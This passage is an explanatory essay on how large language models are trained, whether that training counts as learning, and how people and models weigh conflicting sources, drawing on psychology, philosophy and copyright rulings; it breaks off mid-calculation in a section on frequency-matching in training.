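# Training and learning in AI systems, and whether models read their sources critically

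## What happens when an AI model is trained, and in what senses is that learning?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in a stretch of text and calculates how likely each possible continuation is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Engineers start with a network of more or less random numbers, and a procedure called training adjusts those numbers, using an enormous body of text, until the predictions are good. Nobody writes the model's knowledge into it by hand. Researchers have always called this machine learning. Critics think the word "learning" is too generous, because a person who learns from reading also judges what they read. Whether the critics are right depends on what training does and on which of several meanings of "learning" is intended.

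### Predicting the next token

A model works with text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are a single token, but words in other languages are split more. For example, in the widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of one of Einstein's papers, including three for "Energieinhalt".

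A language model given the words "so long and thanks for" returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the arithmetic with a four-word vocabulary. The network first assigns scores of 1.2 to "all", 0.9 to "the", 0.1 to "your" and −0.5 to "that". The softmax formula then turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to each score and dividing each result by their sum, which yields 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

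The network computes the scores by multiplying and adding many times, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. (It also adds adjustable numbers called "biases", but people usually call all the adjustable numbers "weights".) Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. A plain language model has no separate store of facts or documents, so anything it retains from its training text is in its weights.

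### One step of training

Training needs a measure of error, and text supplies one for free, since the next token is already there on the page. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, played a version of this with people around 1950: they guessed a passage letter by letter, and he corrected them when they went wrong. For a language model, the score in the game is the loss:

L = −Σ log p(next token | preceding text)

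At each position in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The total loss is the sum over all positions, though in practice engineers average over a batch of text, which only changes the scale. In the four-word example, the loss is 0.82 if the text goes on with "all" and 2.53 if it goes on with "that". A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss. The loss grows without limit as the probability nears zero, so confident mistakes add the most to it.

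The next task is to reduce the loss. Lecture slides from Wellesley College compare this to finding the bottom of a river canyon by looking around for the steepest way down and going that way. Height stands for the loss, and position for the current setting of all the weights. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each weight then moves against its slope, by an amount equal to the slope times the learning rate, a number the engineers choose. If the learning rate is too high, the steps overshoot, according to the slides, and if it is too low, training takes too long.

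For example, suppose a model has only two words, "all" and "the", and only two weights, which are the scores of those words. Both scores start at 0, so each word gets a probability of 0.5. The next word in the text is "all", so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. With the softmax, the slope for each score is the probability the model gave the word minus the probability it should have given: 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for "all", and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for "the". At a learning rate of 1, one gradient step raises the score for "all" to 0.5 and lowers the score for "the" to −0.5. The softmax then gives "all" a probability of 0.73, and the loss falls to 0.31.

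Training a real model adjusts billions of weights at once. Each weight affects predictions about many subjects, so a step that improves the model's predictions for one sentence also changes its predictions for others.

If the toy model keeps training in small steps on text where "all" follows three times out of four, its probability for "all" settles near 0.75. The loss measures how well the model's predictions match the text, and has no term for whether a sentence is true or who wrote it. A model might still learn to track these things if they help it predict, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment because the formula doesn't settle it.

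Predicting the next word is a simple task, but a model has to learn a lot to do it well. Jurafsky and Martin give examples of sentences that a model could learn to complete. "The square root of 4 is" requires a little mathematics, and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" requires a fact about Virginia Woolf. If the training text mostly continues "The professor said that" with "he", the model learns to associate professors with men, and it learns this prejudice through the same gradient steps that teach it facts.

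### From raw text to a working assistant

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The text comes mainly from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of snapshots of the web, along with more carefully chosen material such as Wikipedia and books. Engineers filter out duplicate pages, boilerplate and toxic content, so people and their software do some selection among sources before training starts.

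A pretrained model continues text, which may not produce an answer. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", a reasonable next line for a list of exercises but useless as a reply. Fine-tuning addresses this by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The usual kind is instruction tuning, which uses tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each paired with a suitable response. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that only the response tokens count towards it.

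The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training adjusts it towards those that score well. In one form, the score comes from human preferences. The model writes two answers to a prompt, a person (or another model) picks the better one, and training makes answers of that sort more probable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The preferred answer can be false. In one widely used set of preference data, a prompt asks whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the answer claiming that Americans call all processed foods in bottles "smoothies" won because the alternative was just "Yes".

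Another form of training scores the model on tasks where a program can check the answer. In a typical school problem, Herman feeds the birds half a cup of seed every morning and every afternoon from December to February, and the model has to work out how many cups he needs. A response that reaches the correct answer, 90, earns a reward. This method rewards correctness directly, but it works only in fields like mathematics, where a program can do the checking.

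After training, engineers release the model, and its weights usually stay fixed while people use it, though researchers are trying to build systems that keep learning after release. When someone types a question, the software combines it with the developer's standing instructions and the earlier conversation. If the model can call a search engine, the software adds any web pages the search returns to the same text. The model then predicts one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the reply.

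### Learning from the prompt

A model with fixed weights can still take in new information from its prompt. If the prompt includes a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task, the model often does the task correctly. This is called in-context learning, which Jurafsky and Martin define as learning that improves performance without any gradient-based update to the weights. Only the context and the activity it produces inside the network change, and these changes are lost when the conversation ends.

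The ability is older than its name and less mysterious than its reputation suggests. According to *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), researchers were already arguing for "fixed-weight learning" in the early 1990s, and in 2001 Hochreiter and colleagues trained a small network that could fit a new curve from examples in its input. Training on next-token prediction encourages this ability. In a long document, each new token shows how good the last prediction was, so a network that adjusts to what it has just seen will have a lower loss than one that doesn't.

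On one account, a model may get little that is new from a prompt. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that if pretraining text is a mixture of many hidden tasks, examples in a prompt serve more to identify the task than to teach it. This fits the experimental finding that examples with wrong answers can still improve performance, presumably because they show the kind of question and the format of the reply. But the theorem depends on its assumption about the text, and some cases don't look much like recognizing a familiar task. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), for example, lists learning a new language from the prompt among the known abilities.

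A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current LLMs, consists of blocks. One part of each block combines information from across the text, and a second part processes the result with a small network of its own. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed that running such a block with a prompt gives the same result as running it without the prompt after a small change to the second part's weights. The stored weights don't change, but while the prompt is present, the model computes as though it had been trained slightly further. They suggest that this may help explain in-context learning, but their result doesn't establish how far a prompt can take a model beyond what it had already learned.

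### Looking inside

Researchers also study what happens inside a model between input and output. At each token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, and a pattern in those numbers that carries information about something is called a representation. The standard tool for finding one is a probe. This is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to predict some property of the text from the model's internal numbers, leaving the trained model unchanged (Iyyer 2024, *Probing / interpretability*). In an example from the Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, a probe receives the 768 numbers at layer 8 for the sentence "This movie was terrible" and returns "negative" with 98 per cent confidence. This shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from layer 8, but not that the model uses it. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the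 numbers and see whether the output changes.

### What "learning" means

Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, cite a count of more than fifty definitions of learning across psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. Several handbooks on the subject leave it undefined. But most of the disagreement about whether AI models learn involves only three meanings of the word.

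Engineers mostly follow Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997), which treats learning as improvement with experience at some task. In his formal definition, which Imperial College London still teaches in *Definitions of Machine Learning*, a program learns if its performance on a class of tasks T, measured by P, improves with experience E. For a program that plays checkers, T is the game, P might be the share of games it wins, and E is practice. For a language model in pretraining, T is predicting the next token, P is the loss, and E is the text.

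Training is a procedure for lowering the loss, so a training run that works is learning in this sense by definition. Engineers hold some text back from training to test whether the improvement carries over to text the model has not seen, which is the only real check. In-context learning also qualifies, since performance improves with the examples. The definition is useful to engineers because it requires so little. People who deny that models learn do not dispute that their loss goes down.

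Psychologists define learning as a lasting change in behaviour that comes from experience. *Learning in Plants*, an article on whether mimosas can learn, notes that definitions in this tradition treat learning as something researchers infer from behaviour and never observe directly. The change must also come from some experience with the situation, which rules out growth and fatigue, and temporary fluctuations don't count. Training fits this definition rather well, because a fine-tuned model behaves differently from the model it came from, the difference lasts, and the training text caused it. In-context learning is a poor fit because its effects end with the conversation.

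Lövdén and colleagues leave the word "experience" out of their definition of learning because, they remark, few people would accept that computers have any. On their definition, which they intend to cover machines, a system learns when processing information from its environment changes the system in a way that alters what it can do and how it reacts to that information. This definition also covers cases where someone learns a thing and never shows it, which are an old difficulty for purely behavioural definitions. Such cases are a practical problem with language models, since a model may carry information that doesn't appear in its answers. This is one reason to use probes alongside questions.

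It is also debatable which system is doing the learning. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) objects that, although the model changes during training, engineers choose the data, set the targets and decide when to stop, and the finished product retains nothing from its use.

In everyday speech, to learn something is to come to know or understand it. Dictionaries define the word this way, but Lövdén and colleagues point out that this makes learning look easier to define than it is, because "knowledge" and "understanding" are at least as hard to define. Learning in this epistemic sense depends on truth. Nobody can learn that Paris is the capital of Germany, even if they are taught it. If a model is trained on a million pages that put the German government in Paris, its loss on those pages will fall and its answers will change and stay changed.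 An engineer would call that learning, and a psychologist probably would too, but the model would not have come to know anything about Germany. The same is true of a student who memorises a bad textbook, unless the student notices that something is wrong with it.

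## What is the argument that AI systems are trained but do not learn?

Critics who argue that AI models are trained but never learn point to differences between models and human students. For example, a student who reads that the German government is in Paris can look it up and reject the claim, while training on the same sentence just makes a model more likely to repeat it.

Riemer and Peter (2025), of the University of Sydney, make the argument for a general audience in *AI doesn’t really ‘learn’*. They give two reasons. First, people learn from particular experiences, such as failing at something or reading something surprising, whereas a language model encodes mathematical relationships between tokens across a vast amount of text. Second, the model stops learning when training ends, so a user who corrects one of ChatGPT's mistakes does not correct it for anyone else. When ChatGPT seems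 to remember what a user told it last month, the software has kept those facts in a separate database and added them to the prompt.

They sensibly conclude that people should treat these systems as assistants whose work always needs checking. But their two reasons are independent. A model could keep changing after its release and still store only relationships between tokens, or it could have come to understand a subject quite well before its weights were fixed.

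### Four claims

The full argument usually contains four claims:

- On time, a model stops changing when its developer deploys it.
- On agency, engineers choose the model's data and goals.
- On judgement, the model absorbs text without weighing who wrote it.
- On understanding, it stores patterns of words and not the concepts behind them.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. A spam filter that adjusts itself whenever someone marks a message as junk can keep changing for years, but its designers decided what it learns from, and nobody would say it has a concept of fraud. A Go program that improves by playing against itself produces its own training data, but its developers may freeze its weights on the day they release it. Google's original method of ranking web pages counted the links to each page, so in a limited sense it judged sources without using their content. A gullible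 person can understand a pamphlet perfectly and still believe all of it.

The four claims are related in practice. It is hard to notice that two reports conflict without some grasp of what they are about, and a reader who can find a third report is better placed to judge the first two. But evidence for one claim is not evidence for the rest, and people who make the argument often shift from one claim to another. It is close to a plain fact that today's chatbots stop changing on release, while whether they have concepts is one of the most disputed questions in the field.

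### Learning "outsourced" to engineers

Dupoux and colleagues make the strongest recent case that AI systems are trained but do not learn. They start with how children learn. A toddler with a new toy may poke at it, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or stop and daydream about it. The toddler switches between these activities without anyone arranging it.

They sort learning into two basic modes. System A learns from observation, by building a predictive model of its input. For example, six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost much of their sensitivity to monkey faces. System B learns from action, by trying things and adjusting to the results. Children learn to walk this way, and watching adults doesn't necessarily help, because children don't start by imitating how adults move.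 A controller, System M, monitors signals such as uncertainty and prediction error and selects which mode to run and on what input.

On this account, the three systems work together from birth in animals, but engineers keep them apart when developing AI. Pretraining a language model is a very long stretch of System A, and reinforcement learning from human feedback is a separate, later stretch of System B. Engineers do the work of System M when they choose the data and set the targets, which is why Dupoux and colleagues describe learning as "outsourced" to human experts. They write that models learn "essentially nothing" after deployment. They suspect this explains some of the trouble AI systems have in real use, where new cases always turn up and conditions keep changing. They argue that a larger training set can't fix this because it can't include future data.

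The claim about time is easy to test by telling a deployed model something new and checking whether its answers have changed in a new conversation with the memory feature switched off. A lasting improvement from use, without engineers building a new version, would count against the claim, but ordinary chatbots show no such improvement.

Training stops at release because of how companies run their products, though, and nothing in gradient descent requires it to. Riemer and Peter acknowledge that some systems, such as Netflix's recommendations, do learn as they go, but typically at a single task. The answer also depends on what counts as the system. Under Lövdén and colleagues' broad definition of learning, a chatbot together with its database arguably learns a user's name, even though the model inside it doesn't.

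A model that no longer learns may still have learned earlier, just as someone with severe amnesia may still speak French while forming no new memories of events.

The claim about agency also has good support. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a copyright ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge William Alsup described how engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, chose data. The engineers checked books and catalogue records for languages, subjects and whether the authors were famous. They picked the sets they thought best, trained models on them, compared the results and revised the selection. The company came to prize books with well-curated facts and the kind of writing "an editor would approve of".

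A counterexample to this claim would be a system that selects its own material according to what it doesn't yet know, and changes what it practises as it improves. Dupoux and colleagues list several partial examples. In active learning, a model's uncertainty determines which examples it gets next, which can greatly reduce the number it needs. In prioritised replay, a reinforcement learning system returns most often to the past experiences it predicted worst. Automatic curricula generate tasks at the edge of what a system can do. Dupoux and colleagues regard these as isolated fragments of System M, and say AI still lacks a controller that unites them.

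An engineer wrote the rule for choosing in each of these examples, but a critic who rejects them for that reason would have to reject human learning too. Schools set the curriculum for children, and evolution gave them their curiosity. In fact, Dupoux and colleagues propose hardwiring the core rules of System M, as they think evolution has done in animals. The difference in agency is therefore one of degree, though a large one, since a toddler selects far more of what she learns from than a language model does. Dupoux and colleagues present System M as a conceptual sketch. Nobody has yet built the whole system, so the case for it rests on the comparison with animals and on those scattered methods.

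### Absorbing text without judging it

The same paper offers much less support for the claim about judgement. Dupoux and colleagues mention that children learn according to how reliable and trustworthy a person seems, but none of the machine methods they list as counterparts concerns how far to trust an informant. They also don't argue that a language model could not learn to judge this.

Critics who say AI systems are trained but do not learn usually point to the training loss, which ignores who wrote the text. But an astronomy textbook and a flat-earth forum will continue "The Earth is" differently, so a model can still lower its loss by keeping track of the author. It can do this without deciding which author to believe. A model could imitate both sources equally well and still answer a direct question with whichever claim appeared more often in its training text.

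A fair test would separate a source's reliability from how often a claim is repeated. Suppose researchers invent two newspapers and write a few hundred articles for each, on matters a model can check against its earlier training. One newspaper is nearly always right about these matters and the other is often wrong. The two then disagree about something new, such as the year an invented bridge opened, with both dates appearing equally often and in similar wording. After training the model on all the articles, the researchers ask it in several ways when the bridge opened, without mentioning either newspaper.

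A model could give the reliable paper's date by luck, so the researchers repeat the training with the two dates swapped. If the model's answer follows the reliable paper both times, it is weighing its sources, and the claim is false for that model. The critics are right about a model that gives the same date whichever paper printed it, or that changes its answer only when one date appears more often.

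This experiment would test only what a model absorbs in training. A model might weigh two articles well when both are in its prompt, even if its training had treated every page alike. The reverse is also possible.

### "Only statistics"

People often express the claim about understanding by saying that a language model has learned "only statistics". The main reply is that this phrase describes the training objective but does not establish what the trained system computes.

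Suppose engineers train a network to add two whole numbers from 0 to 999, using 10,000 of the million possible sums. The network could lower its loss by storing the 10,000 answers or by arriving at a procedure that adds. Both would satisfy the training objective and give the same answers on those 10,000 sums. On the other 990,000, the procedure would always be right, while the stored answers would be nearly useless. The network could also end up somewhere in between, always getting the final digit right, which depends only on the final digits of the two numbers, and guessing the rest. Researchers have to test the trained network on new sums or look inside it to find out which of these happened, because the loss formula is the same in every case.

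Dupoux and colleagues accept much of this reply. They count language modelling as a form of System A, which they credit with finding abstract representations, from raw sensory features up to conceptual categories. Their reservations are that these representations have no connection to a capacity for action, which makes them hard to ground in real-world behaviour, and that a system that only observes struggles to tell correlation from causation. For example, umbrellas and wet streets appear together, and one way to find out that umbrellas don't wet the streets is to open one on a dry day. These are serious limits on a system's concepts, but they don't show that it has none.

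The reply shows only that a system trained on word prediction might have concepts, which is less than defenders of AI sometimes want. Whether any actual model has them is a separate question that needs evidence.

Some of that evidence could come from behaviour. If a model solves problems whose familiar wording points to the wrong answer, such as a famous riddle with one crucial detail changed, stored phrases are a poor explanation of its success. Other evidence could come from inside the model. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity that seems to record where a cup is in a story. If they alter the pattern so that it places the cup in the kitchen, and the model then changes its answers about who can reach or see the cup, the pattern is working as a record of the situation. That would be evidence against the claim that the model stores only word patterns.

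Some critics would not accept such results. The philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, and the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. A better test score can't refute such arguments, so they have to be assessed as philosophy.

### The comparison in court

Whether training resembles human learning has become a practical question in copyright law, and in June 2025 two judges of the same federal court took opposite views of it within two days. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* complained that language models would bring an explosion of competing works. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright law doesn't protect authors from that kind of competition. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria called this an "inapt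 analogy", because one person with a model can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time. Their disagreement was more about markets than about how models learn. Chhabria did consider how a model takes in a book. He described the exercise of predicting a missing word and concluded, "This is not how a human reads a book." This describes the training objective, and it helped Meta, because law professors supporting the plaintiffs had argued that training on a book is like reading one. Both judges found the training itself to be fair use on the evidence before them, though Chhabria expected that in most cases unlicensed training would turn out to be illegal. Later rulings haven't settled the matter. In September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, and it ruled against a company that had trained a legal search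 engine on a competitor's case summaries. But that product generated no new text, and according to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training*, the court left the question of generative AI open. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) reports that *Bartz* has since settled and that the consolidated cases against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in early November.

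## How well do people weigh, reconcile and override their sources?

People who say that models are trained but do not learn are usually comparing them with a good human reader, who judges sources and sometimes overrules them. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, with mixed results. A worked example of good judgement makes those results easier to assess.

### Weighing two sources

Suppose a reader wants to know whether a bridge opened before 1900. Source A, which is right about such questions 90 per cent of the time, answers yes. Source B, which is right 60 per cent of the time, answers no. The reader knows nothing else about the bridge, so the odds start at 1 to 1.

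Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence. The reader multiplies the starting odds by a ratio for each source. This ratio is the probability of the source's answer if the truth is yes, divided by the probability of that answer if the truth is no. Source A answers yes in 90 per cent of cases where the truth is yes and in 10 per cent where it is no, so its ratio is 9. Source B answers no in 40 per cent of cases where the truth is yes and in 60 per cent where it is no, so its ratio is 2/3.

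odds that A is right = 1 × 9 × 2/3 = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of 86 per cent. A's answer alone would have given 90 per cent, so B's disagreement counts for something, but not much. (The calculation assumes that the two sources make their mistakes independently, and that each is equally reliable whichever answer is true.)

Now suppose the reader finds B's answer on ten websites, all of which copied it from B. The copies add no information, so the probability that A is right should stay at 86 per cent. A reader who mistakes them for ten independent sources will multiply by 2/3 ten times and put that probability at about 14 per cent. Six sources like B would be enough to outweigh A if they really were independent, so the reader has to find out where each website got its answer.

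Sometimes a reader should overrule even a good source. If other evidence had already put the odds at 20 to 1 against A's answer, hearing it from A would raise its probability only to 31 per cent. The reader should become less confident that A is wrong, but should still think so.

### Whether trust needs a reason

In real life nobody tells the reader that A is right 90 per cent of the time. Philosophers have long argued about what entitles people to believe testimony, meaning what they learn from someone else's word. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on testimony quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who pointed out how little most people have checked for themselves. They haven't surveyed the world's geography or made the observations that show the stars to be immensely distant.

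One view, which goes back to David Hume, is that trust needs independent grounds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines it, a hearer is justified in believing a speaker only if the hearer has positive reasons, not ultimately based on more testimony, to think the testimony reliable, and has no unanswered good reason to doubt it. The main argument for this view is that a weaker requirement would permit gullibility, such as believing a random blogger just because nothing counts against what they wrote.

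The independent grounds are hard to get. I might check Alice's reports by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, but sooner or later I must go back to Alice or find a fourth person. Some of Hume's successors reply that a hearer needs grounds only for trusting this speaker on this occasion. If a friend says he has a new puppy, I can go and look at it. But a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Three-year-olds also seem justified in believing their parents, though they have had little chance to check what their parents say.

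Thomas Reid held that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to, and Coady later defended a version of this view. Reid thought that humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and have some sense of when to withhold trust. Critics cite a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey in which you see some aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English, and it reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no reason to doubt the report, but believing it still seems irrational. A compromise view requires adults, but not young children, to have positive reasons for believing what they are told.

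The dispute is roughly about how reliable to assume a source is before seeing its record. A follower of Hume would give an unknown source no weight, while a follower of Reid would give it some. But both think evidence of unreliability should lower trust, so once a source has a record, they expect much the same of a good reader.

### Children choosing whom to believe

Children start using a speaker's record of accuracy early. *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three experiments with 119 preschoolers. In the first, an informant who had been accurate and one who had been inaccurate gave conflicting names for an unfamiliar object. Four-year-olds expected the accurate informant to be right again, went to that person for information and accepted the name that person gave. Three-year-olds did not, though in the second experiment both age groups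 trusted a knowledgeable speaker over an ignorant one.

By four, children also do something like estimating a percentage. Pasquini and colleagues (2007) found that three-year-olds mistrusted anyone who made a single error, whereas four-year-olds compared how often the two informants were wrong. Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) showed 72 four-year-olds a native speaker and a speaker with a foreign accent naming familiar objects. In one condition, one speaker was always right and the other always wrong. In another, they were right 75 and 25 per cent of the time. When the speakers then named new objects, the children followed the more accurate one, whatever her accent.

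Four-year-olds also overrule reliable sources. In two experiments that Clément, Koenig and Harris published in 2004, most of them trusted the previously reliable informant, but according to the abstract on PhilArchive, they ignored that informant when the testimony conflicted with what they had seen.

These experiments make the task easier than usual, because two people contradict each other in front of the child. Ronfard and Lane (2016) point out that children more often hear from one person, usually someone they know, and that three- and four-year-olds tend to go along with a single informant even when that person has been inaccurate. Some of this openness is sensible, because admitting ignorance is not the same as making an error. Kushnir and Koenig (2017), in *What I don't know won't hurt you*, found that children accept new claims from a speaker who earlier admitted not knowing something.

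Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic vigilance* that humans have many mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. The paper surveys several fields and reports no new experiment, so it is better evidence that such mechanisms are plausible than that they work well. Its most useful claim is that the major problem is honesty, because the interests of speakers and hearers rarely coincide exactly. The bridge example, by contrast, treats a source's errors as accidents. A company's press office may be right about nearly everything except the safety of its product, so its record on subjects where it had nothing to gain would be a poor guide to its reliability on safety.

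### Historians, students and fact-checkers

In *Historical Problem Solving*, Wineburg (1991) asked eight historians and eight high school seniors to think aloud while they examined documents and pictures of the Battle of Lexington, which opened the American Revolution. In *Understanding Historical Thinking at Historic Sites*, Baron (2012) describes two of the habits Wineburg identified. "Sourcing" means looking at who produced a document before reading it, and "corroboration" means comparing documents with one another.

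In a later paper, Wineburg recalls that the historians kept second-guessing themselves and adding qualifications, whereas the students quickly formed an interpretation and typically didn't revisit it. Knowledge of the period probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Wineburg notes that four of the eight historians did not consider themselves specialists in American history. However, the study had only sixteen participants.

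A generation later, Wineburg tested whether historians' skill would carry over to the web. A Virginia textbook for fourth-graders showed why that skill was needed there. The *Washington Post* reported in 2010 that the book claimed, without evidence, that thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy. Its author said she had done her research on the internet, and one of her sources was the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans.

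*Lateral Reading* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2017) reports a study in which ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated live websites. They could click on links, open new tabs and search as they normally would. In one task they had up to ten minutes to compare articles on bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the profession's main body, with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred members and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples.

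Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Five of the historians wouldn't choose between the two, and 60 per cent of the students chose the College. The fact-checkers all scored 2 out of 2 for their conclusions about the College's site, while the historians averaged 0.7 and the students 0.16.

The fact-checkers did better largely because they read less of the page. One spent eight seconds on it before searching for the organisation's name, and on average they left after about half a minute. Wineburg and McGrew call this "lateral reading", which means opening new tabs to see what others say about a site before reading what it says about itself. Most historians stayed and read closely. Seven of the ten commented on the article's references, which reassured them, and several thought the site looked scientific. One student trusted it partly because of its font and logo.

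In another task, participants had to evaluate an article on minimumwage.com arguing that higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. The site describes itself as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which claims to sponsor nonpartisan research. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created both the site and the institute. All ten fact-checkers discovered the firm's role, as did six historians and 40 per cent of the students, although most students needed a prompt to start looking for a sponsor. One historian searched for the site's backers, but she typed its name as two words, got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating, and gave up.

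The samples were small, the tasks resembled the fact-checkers' everyday work, and the researchers chose sites whose appearance was misleading. But the gaps were large, and the groups that did worse were not weak readers. The historians had doctorates, and the students attended Stanford, which had rejected 95 per cent of its applicants the year before. Two historians left the page quickly and did about as well as the fact-checkers, so historians can use the method, though most of the others hadn't learned it.

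Ignoring who wrote a text can be good practice in some fields. Wineburg and McGrew cite a comparison of academics in which mathematicians deliberately ignored a paper's author, since knowing who it was "would only be a distraction". A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but someone reading about a battle or a lobbying group usually has to decide whom to trust.

### Repetition, retraction and forgetting

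Even well-informed people are more inclined to call a statement true if they have seen it before, although that shouldn't count in its favor. This tendency is known as the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is fluency, meaning that a familiar sentence is easier to process and people take the ease as a sign of truth.

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) found that repeating a statement makes people rate it as truer, even when it contradicts what they know. Participants saw a set of statements and later rated the truth of a mixture of old and new ones. The researchers checked separately which facts the participants knew. Most psychologists had assumed that knowledge limits the effect, so that repeating "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" would not sway anyone who knew that the Pacific is larger.

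Fazio and colleagues also compared two accounts of how people make these judgements. People might search their memory first and rely on fluency only when they find nothing, or rely on fluency first and consult their knowledge only when fluency gives no answer. The second account fitted the data better, though researchers are still examining it, as in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025). Repetition made participants less likely to use what they knew but didn't erase it, since they could still answer correctly when asked directly. A higher rating on a questionnaire also falls short of a belief that someone would act on. Still, giving a claim more credit because it has been repeated is a milder form of the error of the ten copied websites, and researchers can look for it in language models too.

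People also often keep relying on information after it has been retracted, which is called the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one corrected this, saying the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint and gas when asked to explain features of the fire such as its thick smoke. In Bayesian terms, a fully retracted report should multiply the odds by 1, but these readers were still multiplying by a larger number.

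People may keep using a corrected claim partly because the correction usually has to repeat it, which makes it more familiar. Another reason seems to be that the correction leaves part of the story unexplained. People relied less on the paint and gas explanation when the reports offered a different cause, such as arson. So a reader may understand a correction and still use the old claim because nothing has replaced it.

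The sleeper effect is a failure of memory more than of judgement. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues measured American soldiers' opinions after an army propaganda film. The film influenced the soldiers more after nine weeks than after five days, although persuasion normally fades. Hovland first suggested that they had forgotten the untrustworthy source and remembered the message. Later experiments showed that people could often still name the source, so he proposed instead that the link between source and message weakens. Someone may remember both an argument and an unreliable speaker but not recall, when the subject comes up, that the argument came from that speaker.

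Psychologists argued for decades about whether the sleeper effect was real, and reviews in the 1970s advised giving up on it. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined the available experiments. Among people who had received a reason to discount the message, agreement rose over time by an average of 0.08 to 0.09 standard deviations. This increase is tiny, and the low end of its margin of error is close to zero. The average study had only 27 people in this condition, too few to detect even an effect twice as large.

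The effect is larger under some conditions. In one experiment in the review, participants read a case for a four-day working week, followed by a note disclaiming it. The note at first cancelled the message's effect, but opinions later moved towards the message by 0.44 standard deviations. Kumkale and Albarracín found that opinions moved more when the warning came after the message and when people had more ability or motivation to think about it. Careful reading can therefore make the problem worse, because someone who has thought hard about an argument remembers it well but may still forget where it came from.

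### What to expect of a model

Critical reading is a trained skill, and people have it unevenly. It begins to appear by the age of four, but people who are expert at judging sources in an archive may not be good at judging them on the web. Most of the Stanford students read uncritically even though they can learn, so uncritical reading by a model doesn't show that it can't learn.

How well a model judges its sources relative to people depends on which people it is compared with. A model that can't favor the informant who has been right more often when it faces a new question does worse than an ordinary four-year-old. A model that takes a lobbying group's description of itself at face value does no worse than many historians, but much worse than a fact-checker.

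Comparisons between people and models should also match their conditions. The fact-checkers succeeded by leaving the page, so it would be unfair to compare them with a model that has no search tool. It would also be unfair to compare what a model retains from training with what a person concludes while still able to consult the documents. The better human comparison for training is what people believe weeks later, when they may remember the argument but not its source.

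Someone deciding whether to rely on a model needs a stricter standard than the human average. If a model wrongly summarises conflicting reports about a drug, it hardly helps the user that a typical undergraduate would have made the same mistake. The user needs a figure close to the 86 per cent in the bridge example, and needs it not to fall when ten more websites copy the wrong answer.

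## Does training teach a model which sources to trust?

Training can teach a model a lot about its sources. In some experiments, models came to rely more on a source that had been right before. But a careful reader wouldn't find a claim more credible because ten websites copied it, whereas in ordinary training each copy is another passage for the model to predict.

### What the loss rewards

Suppose an encyclopedia states once that a bridge opened in 1895, while posts on a forum state three times that it opened in 1905. All four sentences begin "The bridge opened in", and nothing shows where they came from. The model has to divide its probability between the two dates. Its average loss is lowest when it matches the frequencies, with 25 per cent for 1895 and 75 per cent for 1905:

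average loss = −(0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75) = 0.56

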